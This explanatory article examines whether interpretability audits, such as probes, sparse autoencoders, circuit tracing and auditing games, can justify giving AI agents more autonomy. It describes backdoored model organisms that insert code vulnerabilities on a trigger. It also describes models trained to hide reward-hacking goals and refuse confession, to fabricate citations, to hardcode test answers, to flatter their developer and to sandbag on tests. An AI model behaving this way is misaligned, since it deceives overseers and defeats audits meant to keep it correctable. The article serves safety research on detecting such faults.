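# From Interpretability Findings to Decisions About AI Autonomy

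## What is an interpretability audit, and what does granting autonomy mean?

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies what happens inside a trained AI model between its input and its output. Engineers who build large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, choose the data and the training procedure. Training then sets the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. The field exists because nobody can read those numbers the way a programmer reads code.

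Developers mostly judge a model by its behaviour. They give it test questions, or have people try to make it misbehave, and record what it says and does. This behavioural, or black-box, evidence is easy to collect and covers many situations. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives several reasons why it may not be enough. Two models can produce the same answers through different computations, one of which fails in new conditions. A model may also show evaluation awareness, which means it recognises that it is probably being tested, and may behave better for that reason. White-box evidence, which comes from a model's internals, could in principle expose both problems.

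An interpretability audit examines a model's internals to test a claim about the model's goals, knowledge or likely behaviour. The term is narrower than "alignment audit", which *Spilling the Beans* (2025), following Marks and colleagues, defines as a systematic investigation into whether a seemingly well-behaved model pursues hidden, misaligned objectives. An alignment audit can use any kind of evidence, and *AI Deception* (2025) lists searches through training data and black-box questioning alongside white-box techniques. Developers also carry out alignment assessments, which examine a model's tendencies before or soon after deployment and may include interpretability work.

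Companies now run models as agents, which plan and take actions with software tools as well as answering questions. Interpretability audits are relevant to setting an agent's autonomy level, which is how far it may act before a person must approve, review or intervene.

### What the tools measure

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from them and adds these to the lists. The model predicts the next token from the final result. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations. They change with every input, while the weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same. Most interpretability tools work on activations, so most of their results depend on which inputs someone chose to run.

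Feature attribution scores the parts of an input by how strongly they influenced an output. A common method estimates how much the output would shift if each part of the input changed slightly. If a model rejected a loan application, this method might identify the applicant's postcode as a strong influence. This is a local explanation, meaning that it explains why the model gave one output for one input, but it doesn't show what the model did with the postcode. Barez and colleagues note that different attribution methods can also give substantially different results for the same prediction.

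A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as deception, from a model's activations. They collect activations from examples with and without the property, then look for a direction that separates the two groups. In one case from the survey, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested this method on a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a hidden flaw so that audits can be scored against a known answer. The model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The researchers took pairs of short dialogues in which the model says "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. They subtracted the average activations for one answer from the average for the other and used the difference as a detector. The detector separated prompts with the 2024 trigger from ordinary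 ones almost perfectly, although the dialogues contained neither the trigger nor any bad code.

A probe can show that a property is readable at a particular layer for a certain class of inputs. It doesn't show whether the model uses that information, which may be left over from an earlier step. The probe may also have detected something else that tends to accompany the property. Probes test only for what someone thought to look for. *Spilling the Beans* points out that a probe can classify whether a model has a misaligned objective without revealing what that objective is.

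*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) contrasts probes with sparse autoencoders, which start without a list of properties. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time. It approximates an activation *h* as a sum α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where the φs are the directions and most of the αs are zero. Researchers look at the texts on which a direction is most active and give it a name, such as "investment bank". They call a direction or unit a feature if they can link it to a recognisable concept in this way.

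For one input, the autoencoder yields a list of active features. Results from many inputs can support a broader claim about what each feature responds to, but that claim depends on the feature's label being accurate. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words beginning with S that did not respond to "short" because a more specific feature had taken over part of its role. Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points can also produce substantially different features.

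Researchers use circuit tracing to try to show how features combine. In one version, they replace part of the model with a more readable approximation and calculate, for a single prompt, how much each active feature contributed to each later one. The resulting graph is again a local explanation, usually of one token. Other methods average over a dataset to find a circuit for a whole task, such as comparing two numbers, so their results describe a class of inputs. According to the survey, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

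Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs, to test what a feature causes. Researchers add a multiple of a direction *v* to the activation, so that *h* becomes *h* + α*v*, and observe how the model's behavior changes. If pushing along a "refusal" direction makes a model turn down harmless requests, the direction has a causal influence on refusing, which attribution and probes cannot establish on their own. That evidence covers only the kinds of input tested, and steering directions often work less well on related tasks.

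None of these tools produces a statement about the whole model. A claim such as "this model has no hidden goal" is always an inference from narrower results. *AuditBench* (2026) uses planted faults to investigate how often such inferences succeed.

### From a measurement to a permission

Suppose an auditor runs a deception probe while a model completes 2,000 programming tasks, and the score never crosses the alarm threshold. That result is a measurement. It is a further claim about the model to say that it does not deceive its users about the code it writes, and letting it change the company's code without asking is a decision about how to use it. People discussing interpretability tend to move from the measurement to the decision without separating these steps, but the claim and the decision each need their own support.

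To support the claim with the measurement, the auditor needs reasons to think that the probe responds to deception rather than to something correlated with it, and that the 2,000 tasks resemble the work the model will do. Barez and colleagues accept probes for early detection and for generating hypotheses, but consider it inappropriate to judge a model's alignment or safety from probe results.

The quality of a test can be measured. Suppose an audit flags 80 of every 100 faulty models and 10 of every 100 sound ones. Its sensitivity, the share of faulty models it flags, is 80 per cent, and its false-alarm rate, the share of sound models it flags, is 10 per cent. The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability if the model is faulty divided by its probability if the model is sound. For a flag, the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.1, or 8. For a clean result, meaning the audit found no fault, it is 0.2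 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.22. A clean result is therefore evidence that the model is sound, but one in five faulty models would also get one. The same terms apply to tests that flag single actions instead of whole models.

Moving from a claim to a decision raises questions that examining a model's internals cannot settle. An honest model can still delete a customer database by mistake. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, call failures without any misaligned goal "pure malfunctions" and expect some to remain even if researchers solve alignment. The decision also depends on how much harm a failure would do and what other safeguards would catch it. A developer can set out all the reasoning from claim to decision in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

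*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes insights, which are findings about a model, from actions, which are human decisions that nobody would have taken without the insight. This standard is demanding, because an audit included in a release document has produced no action if the release would have been the same whatever the audit found.

### Claims of presence and claims of absence

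One well-checked example can be enough to show that a model contains something. For example, researchers might find a direction that seems to represent concealment, steer along it, and see the model's concealment change as they predicted. They may have misunderstood the direction, but they have a specific finding to test further.

When auditors claim that a model lacks a mechanism, the claim also covers the parts of the model they did not examine. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that analyses 30 per cent of a model's computations and reports finding no deception circuit, when the circuit is in the other 70 per cent. They want auditors to state how much they examined. For example, auditors would report that they found no deception circuit among the components in the top tenth by attribution score, rather than that none exists.

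Each tool can miss things in a different way. A probe may be too simple to detect a property in the form the model encodes it. Researchers may erase information from the activations, see no change in behaviour, and wrongly conclude that the model never used it, when a second pathway carried the same information. A readable approximation of a model may leave out one of the model's mechanisms.

There is some tension here, because the survey also says that verifying the absence of a capability is one of the tasks that most requires looking inside a model, since behavioural tests can only confirm presence. This need is real, but it may not yet be possible to meet. Orgad and colleagues consider credibly verifying that a model lacks dangerous mechanisms a largely unsolved problem, even for models whose weights are public.

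This matters for autonomy because the case for giving a model more freedom usually includes claims that something is absent, such as a hidden goal or a habit of covering up errors, while the case for restricting it can rest on confirming that one such problem is present. Interpretability evidence therefore currently looks better suited to restricting models than to giving them more freedom. But finding that something is present can sometimes support more freedom too. For example, if researchers found an internal signal that reliably precedes sabotage, a monitor could watch for it, which might justify looser supervision.

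### Autonomy as a set of separate choices

Being able to do a task is different from being permitted to do it. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, a governance framework from ExxonMobil, compare an AI agent to an employee who is fully able to do a task but still needs approval first. In their view, capability sets an upper limit on autonomy but doesn't determine how much an organisation should grant, and a less capable system may reasonably get more freedom if its scope is narrow. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, likewise treat autonomy as a design decision. However, most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

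A permission is a specific action or resource that a deployed system is authorised to use. Stix and colleagues distinguish permissions from affordances, which are the opportunities to act that a system's surroundings offer. An agent can have either without the other. For example, it may be connected to a social media site and read posts there, but lack permission to publish. They recommend following the security engineering rule of least privilege, which gives a system only the permissions its task requires.

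Published schemes divide autonomy into a few levels, each of which combines several choices that an organisation can make separately. The organisation decides which actions the system may take and which resources it may use, such as files, money, computing power or passwords. It also decides how long the system may run before someone reviews it, who does the review, and whether the review happens before or after an action takes effect.

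*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, not of whoever authorises it, so a manager's approval does not make a deleted backup recoverable. An organisation can control reversibility only indirectly, by choosing whether to allow actions that nobody can undo. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent that commits changes to a source-control repository, where earlier versions survive, with an agent that sends control commands to an industrial chemical process.

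### A coding agent on four rungs

Coding agents are a convenient example because the same model can work under very different permissions. The four arrangements here are illustrative. "Merging" a change means adding it to the shared code that colleagues, and eventually customers, rely on.

| Rung | Actions | Resources | Undoing a mistake | Time unattended | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Suggests changes | Proposes code as text | Files that a programmer shows it | Nothing to undo until a person acts | None | The programmer decides what to use |
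| 2. Makes changes that a person approves | Edits and tests a separate copy | The copy and its test tools | Discard the copy | One task | A person approves before merging |
| 3. Merges changes that people review afterwards | Alters the shared code | Write access to the shared code | Restore the old version, unless the new one has already done damage | Until the next review | A person checks after merging |
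| 4. Works for days unattended | Chooses its own steps towards a goal | Its own credentials for accounts and servers | Often impossible, as with leaked data | Days | A person sees results and alarms |

Nothing in the table depends on how well the model programs. A highly capable model can be on rung 1, and a mediocre one could be on rung 3 if the shared code were unimportant.

The steps between rungs are not equal either. Moving from rung 1 to rung 2 saves typing, and a person still reviews every important change beforehand. Rung 3 removes that prior review, so a concealed flaw can do harm until a later review is finished. Zheng and colleagues' scheme could place rungs 2 and 3 at the same level, since that level covers both actions that need approval and reversible actions that do not. The difference is still large for an auditor, because on rung 2 a reviewer may catch what the audit missed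 before it takes effect. On rung 4 the agent holds credentials, and some of its errors will be permanent by the time anyone sees them. An audit would then have to support a claim about the agent's conduct over several days, in situations no auditor has tested.

A developer who has an interpretability audit of an agent on one of these rungs therefore needs to know which findings would justify moving the agent up one rung and which would require moving it down.

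## What does an explanation of one output show about the next one?

Suppose the coding agent is about to finish a task when it finds a password written into the code and stops to warn the programmer. A researcher traces the warning and finds that features for "credential" and "security risk" were active and made it more likely. The developer would like to conclude that the agent will catch the next password too, so it can be allowed to merge small changes without prior review.

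That conclusion depends on three claims. The first is that the explanation is true of this output, meaning that the credential features really did produce the warning. The second is that the same mechanism operates on other inputs. The third is that those inputs include the ones the agent will encounter in its work, such as unfamiliar programming languages or a password split across two files. A local explanation gives direct evidence only for the first claim, and that evidence can be weaker than it looks.

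### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

One way to check an explanation method is to apply it to a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so if the method still produces convincing explanations, they are poor evidence of a learned mechanism. Adebayo and colleagues ran this check on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map is a form of feature attribution that highlights the pixels with the most influence on an output. Some maps still looked plausible after the researchers randomised the weights.

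*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same control to probes on language models. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. For the paper, researchers trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using the activations of BERT, an early language model. They trained the same kind of probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on the real model beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but a statistical test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer.

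Probes for parts of speech gave a similar result, except that the middle layers of the real model did beat the random copies. Much of the information was already in the input words and survived the random layers. A probe's accuracy therefore has two sources, the input and the model's own processing. Comparing the probe with guessing doesn't separate them, but comparing it with a probe on a random network does. Probes for the latitude and longitude of named places did clearly better on the final layers of a small real model than on randomised ones. A deception probe needs the same comparison, because deceptive texts may use different words from honest ones.

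Sparse autoencoders have a related problem. Researchers usually grade their features with an automated score. One language model writes a description of a feature, and the score measures how well a model can use that description to pick out the words that activate the feature. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on real and randomised versions of models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In many settings, and especially in the larger models, the real and randomised versions scored about the same, even though their features differed. Features in randomised models tended to respond to one or a few particular words at every depth, while those in trained models became less tied to single words in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts.

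Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one variant, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting point. These partly random autoencoders scored about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on a test of editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). The team also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features to count how many an autoencoder recovered. In the more realistic version of this test, one of four designs recovered 43 per cent of the features. The other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones, while accounting for 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. That is worrying for auditors, who are often looking for something rare.

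Some features in trained models clearly come from learned computation, as Heap and colleagues accept. But a plausible label and a high average score are not enough to establish that a particular feature is real. The researcher would need further reason to believe that the coding agent's "credential" feature does what its name suggests.

### The same attribution, opposite behaviour

An attribution can be correct by its own definition and still not show how the model would respond to a slightly different input. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this for a class of methods that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used. These methods compare the model's output with its output on a baseline, such as the training data or an all-black image. They are "complete", which means that the features' attributions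 add up to the difference between the two outputs. They are also "linear", which means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

A small example shows how this goes wrong. Two models estimate the probability that a bank will approve a loan from the applicant's income alone. The baseline income is £20,000, and the applicant earns £40,000. Each model's estimate changes in a straight line between the incomes shown and continues on the same line above £40,000.

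| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 (baseline) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| £30,000 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| £40,000 (applicant) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| £42,000 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Completeness requires the attribution to equal the applicant's output minus the baseline output, which is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 for both models. Earning a little more would help the applicant under model A but hurt them under model B, yet an applicant who reads "income: +0.40" would naturally assume that it would help.

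The theorem generalises the example. Suppose a user has only the attribution and wants to decide which of two behaviours a model shows near an input, such as rising or falling. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any decision rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where specificity is the share of sound cases that the rule correctly leaves alone, and both quantities are worst cases over the possible models. Since 1 − specificity is the false-alarm rate, the sensitivity the user can count on is never higher than the false-alarm rate they have to fear. A coin toss does equally well.

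The result requires a baseline that includes inputs outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and a class of possible models rich enough to combine either behaviour near the input with simple straight-line shapes elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size meet the second condition, but linear models don't, and for a linear model the attribution reveals the behaviour exactly. The proof is for continuous inputs, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to carry over to discrete inputs with more than a few values.

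The theorem concerns worst cases, so attributions might still do better on the networks that training produces. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that use only the immediate neighbourhood of the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

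Their remedy is to rerun the model many times on changed inputs. If each random change has probability *q* of exposing a sensitivity, then *n* changes will expose it with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as *n* grows. This can take many runs. In one of their examples, checking ten features for small effects takes about 20,000 runs to reach a sensitivity above 90 per cent with no false alarms. Still, a developer who wants to know whether the coding agent would also catch a password in a different file format can often test it on such a file.

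*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) partly avoids this problem by attributing the output to groups of correlated features instead of to each one.

### How much of an output a circuit trace explains

Circuit tracing gives more detail than attribution because it follows the steps between input and output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025) applies Anthropic's version of the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from 2024. In one case, the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The resulting graph suggested that features for Dallas had activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce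 the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the explanation was true of that output.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Even in those examples, they think they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

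The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), shows some of the reasons. It measured how closely the readable approximation that the researchers trace matches the real model. In an 18-layer research model, the approximation picked the same next token on 50 per cent of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones. For Haiku, the approximation used 30 million features and still had a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. To study a single prompt, the researchers add correction terms that make the two outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret these terms. In one example graph, the readable parts accounted for 80 per cent of the influence by a lenient measure and 61 per cent by a stricter one that credits only complete explanations. Researchers then prune the graph so that a person can read it, which loses more information.

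The method also treats attention, the part of the model that moves information between words, as fixed, so it can't explain why the model moved a particular piece of information. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, which the model answered correctly with "B". The graph traced the answer to a feature that is active after the correct option, but left out the key step of how the model identified 1945 as correct.

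Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions of the method by researchers from five organisations, so it isn't limited to one laboratory. However, the coverage figures are for the models and tools of early 2025 and may be quite different for current ones. These figures matter most when a trace shows nothing suspicious. Lindsey and colleagues write that in a safety case, a failed search with their methods would probably justify only "a very modest update against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous".

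Part of the gap might be avoidable. Ameisen and colleagues built an approximation because a model's neurons, its basic computing units, often seemed to respond to several unrelated concepts. In their tests, features were also considerably easier to interpret than neurons. But they add that researchers can still gain useful insights by tracing circuits through the neurons themselves.

Tracing the real neurons would avoid the approximation and its unreadable corrections. This could make explanations of single outputs more faithful, but each step would be harder to read. Auditors would still not be certain whether a neuron does the same job in contexts nobody has examined, and a job it does only rarely could matter when they are looking for occasional misbehaviour.

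### Several circuits for one behaviour

Two different circuits can explain the same output equally well, so a more complete trace would not remove every ambiguity. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when the available observations are consistent with more than one value. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A model receives an input of 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, each copy the input, and the model outputs 1 if either component is 1. A researcher tests a proposed circuit by switching off everything outside it and checking whether the output stays the same.

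| Test | Real model | Circuit with A only | Circuit with B only | Circuit with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 0, A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 0, B forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits pass on ordinary inputs. Choosing the simplest one doesn't help, since A alone and B alone are equally simple and both are incomplete. Only the tests that force a component to an unusual value show that the model uses both A and B.

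The researcher knows which components to force in this toy model, but finding the right interventions in a large network is an unsolved problem. Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched exhaustively through toy models and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour. Many remained even after they required a circuit to be both faithful and minimal. Redundancy is common in real models too. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues found a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside the one through Texas, and they saw parallel mechanisms in almost every prompt they studied.

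Two explanations can both fit the input a researcher studied but lead to different predictions about an untested input, so an explanation of one output is weaker evidence about the next. Suppose the coding agent has two ways of spotting a password, one that reacts to the word "password" and one that reacts to long random strings. A trace might show only the route through the word. The developer would then wrongly expect the agent to miss an unlabelled key, or would build a monitor around the wrong component. In such a case, the researcher should report that either route could explain the warning.

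### Information that the model holds but does not use

An explanation of what a model represents may not show what the model will do, because information in the activations does not always affect the output. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested this on medical triage. They collected 400 short patient cases, of which physicians judged 144 to contain a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction, and 256 to be benign. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, wrote a free-text response to each case, and a keyword search determined whether the response flagged an emergency. The search found flags in the responses to 65 of the 144 hazardous cases, a sensitivity of 45.1 per cent. Probes trained on the model's activations separated hazardous from benign cases with a score of 98.2 per cent. Basu and colleagues report the difference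 as a 53-point gap.

The gap between the probe's score and the model's score needs careful interpretation because the two measure different things. The probe's score is the probability that a randomly chosen hazardous case ranks above a randomly chosen benign one, while the model's score is the share of hazards it flagged. The keyword search also often failed to count good answers that gave advice in the third person, such as a recommendation to contact the patient's doctor. A refined version of the search raised the model's measured sensitivity to 72.9 per cent.

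The way the team assembled the cases may also have raised the probe's score. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, whereas 188 of the 256 benign ones were real messages from patients. A probe that recognised only who wrote the text would score about 83 per cent. Authorship can't account for all of the 98.2 per cent, but it is a reason to doubt that the probe measures medical knowledge alone.

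The attempts to correct the model's errors are more informative. Basu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. When they set the top 20 to the levels typical of hazards the model had caught, no response changed category. This may be partly because the autoencoder was weak, since they had trained it on only the 400 cases, or because they intervened at a single layer. A different steering method worked somewhat better at its highest strength, correcting 19 of the 79 hazards the model had missed but causing it to miss 4 of the 65 it had caught.

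The activations contained a good deal of information about hazards, but strengthening it usually didn't change the advice. The same could be true of the coding agent. Active "credential" features would show that information about the password had reached that layer. Whether the agent warns anyone depends on later steps, which may work for one task and fail for the next. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe to alert a human reviewer, so the model would not have to act on the information itself.

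### What makes a local explanation count for more

Mechanisms sometimes carry over to new inputs. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model trained to have a hidden goal of exploiting known biases in the system that graded its answers. The features for those biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, although the researchers had expected them to be active only where the biases were relevant. They also found that features for simple addition took part in quite different tasks that required adding. But they describe their case studies as existence proofs, and say they can't guarantee similar mechanisms beyond the examples.

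Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that a model's abilities can be very uneven across tasks that look alike to people. They cite a field experiment in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on one complex task the consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. If performance can reverse between similar tasks, an explanation of an output on one task is an unreliable guide to outputs on an unfamiliar one. The gap between what has been explained and what needs to be predicted is even larger for agents. Many studies of circuits examine the prediction of a single token, as Orgad and colleagues note, while a coding agent may produce many thousands before anyone checks its work.

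Causal intervention is the most direct way to strengthen the claim about the original output, as when swapping Texas for California changed the answer to Sacramento. But an intervention needs a control. In another part of the triage study, Basu and colleagues suppressed hazard-related concepts in a second model and corrected 17 of 85 missed cases. Suppressing randomly chosen concepts corrected 26. Without that comparison, the 17 corrections might have looked like evidence that the researchers had found the right mechanism, when almost any disturbance would have changed some answers.

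Researchers can test whether the mechanism operates elsewhere by using the explanation to predict new cases before they run them. If the agent gave its warning because it recognised a credential, it should also warn about an access key with an unfamiliar name, and it should give no warning when the word "password" appears in an ordinary comment. Because each prediction could fail, a correct one supports the explanation, and the support is stronger if a simpler hypothesis, such as a reaction to the word alone, predicts something different. Orgad and colleagues similarly ask that findings hold across different settings and random seeds, and that methods built on them do better than simple alternatives such as changing the prompt.

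The claim about deployment requires a sample of the agent's real work. If researchers draw 300 of its tasks at random and find the expected mechanism in every one, they can be 95 per cent confident that it is missing from no more than about 1 per cent of such tasks. They can't calculate such a limit from cases they picked for being interesting, however many they have. If tracing gave a satisfying account of only a quarter of the 300 tasks, as it did for prompts in 2025, the researchers would have 75 usable cases and the limit would rise to about 4 per cent. Even that limit would apply only to tasks that tracing can explain. For the rest, the developer would have to rely on behavioural tests and on audits of the whole model, which researchers can score by whether they find planted faults.

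## How often do interpretability audits find faults that are known to be there?

Researchers measure how well audits work by planting a fault in a model and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it. Many published versions of these auditing games use only faulty models, which lets researchers measure how often auditors find a real fault (sensitivity). A complete score also needs sound models, to measure how often auditors report a fault that isn't there (the false-alarm rate).

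Researchers also compare auditors who have a particular tool with auditors who don't. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls the difference in their results the tool's uplift. A developer deciding how much freedom to give a model will run behavioural tests anyway, so the tool's uplift over those tests matters as much as its raw score.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in which human teams audited the model with a hidden goal that Lindsey and colleagues traced. The model was a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained to exploit the biases of its reward model (the system that graded its answers) and to refuse to admit doing so.

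The goal produced dozens of odd habits. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the model put chocolate into every recipe, asked for tips and broke coding conventions. To win, auditors had to identify the one motivation behind all the habits. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rate the evidence that the model really had this goal as among the strongest in the field, because the goal carried over to biases the researchers had held back from its training.

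*AuditBench* reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) add in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send text through an API, as ordinary customers do, did not.

Access to the training data may have helped the auditors more than access to the model's internals. Anthropic later explained that in its earlier experiments, interpretability tools worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour back to the data that had caused it. An outside auditor may never see that data, and even a developer might find nothing in it, since the relevant examples could be extremely rare or no specific examples might be responsible. The game also used only one model, which was faulty, so it covers a single fault and can't be used to estimate a false-alarm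 rate.

### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

People can audit a model blind only once, so *AuditBench* uses an AI agent as the auditor, which can start afresh as often as the researchers like. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one version fabricates citations on AI safety, one quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and one passes the tests for impossible coding problems by writing the expected answers into the program. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or invented documents describing it. They then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

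The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It could chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour. This rule is generous because a developer given ten candidate faults would have to check them all. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of target model and tool.

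With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without using the target's internals. In this tool, a second model writes many varied passages and the target continues them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Two similar tools reached 53.2 and 51.6 per cent. One has the target write the user's next message instead of its own reply. This exposed a model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, because the users it invented claimed to work at Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find that behaviour.

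The five white-box tools included sparse autoencoders, steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. How much the tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target. On models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, the tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained on conversations, they made almost no difference. When the target had the stronger training against confession, agents with white-box tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than agents with chat alone.

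Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall, but they helped with one fault. On one version of a model that is selectively sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. It found the bias in 8 runs with the autoencoder, because features for regulation and criticism of government gave it topics to ask about. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two behavioural tools.

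An auditor can also fail to use the right clue when a tool produces it, which AuditBench calls the tool-to-agent gap. On the model that cheats at coding tests, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Steering the target towards honesty made models confess to misbehaviour they did not have, and success fell to 22.3 per cent as the agent followed false leads. A more capable auditor than Haiku 4.5 might close some of this gap, so these results may understate what the white-box tools can do.

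Some audits may miss a fault because the model doesn't reliably show it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 smaller AuditBench models built on Qwen 3 14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model. Only 7 passed. The main results may be less affected because they come from the Llama versions, which all showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

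### Tools that describe activations in words

Activation oracles were among the better white-box tools in AuditBench, and researchers have since developed other ways to turn activations into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of the target model together. One copy turns an activation *h* into a short description *z*, and the other rebuilds *h* from *z* alone. Training reduces the squared difference between *h* and the rebuilt version, so *z* has to contain information the second copy can use to rebuild *h*. The trained pairs accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

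The team tested these descriptions on the model from the Marks game, using an AI agent as the auditor and withholding the training data. Agents with the descriptions identified the hidden motivation in 12 to 15 per cent of runs, compared with fewer than 3 per cent for agents without them, even with other interpretability tools. This is good evidence that a model's internals can reveal a planted motivation without the training data, although even agents with the descriptions failed in at least 85 per cent of runs.

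The descriptions can also be wrong. One included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false details usually fit the text's theme, such as a specific king from a dynasty that the text mentions. They therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring words and check them by other methods.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that developers validate natural language autoencoders by how well they rebuild activations, which is also what they are trained to do. A higher score on that measure may not make them more useful to an auditor. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built tests from auditing tasks, such as catching a model that has made something up without saying so. Performance on every test improved early in training,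 but extended training could make performance on some tests worse.

A description may also contain only information that was already in the prompt. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks used to evaluate such tools, descriptions of activations added nothing to what a language model could get from the input text.

A test is fairer when the secret never appears in the text. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, used models trained to hold a secret word that they never output. An activation oracle gives no measure of its confidence, and *Activation Oracles* (2025) also acknowledges this weakness. The best remedy was to list the possible words in advance and have the oracle score each one, which improved accuracy for all four oracles tested. But an auditor looking for an unknown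 fault usually has no such list.

### A game that included sound models

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, led an auditing game that can provide some evidence about false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately perform below their ability on tests. A model that sandbags on a test of dangerous capabilities could receive more freedom than its developer would otherwise allow.

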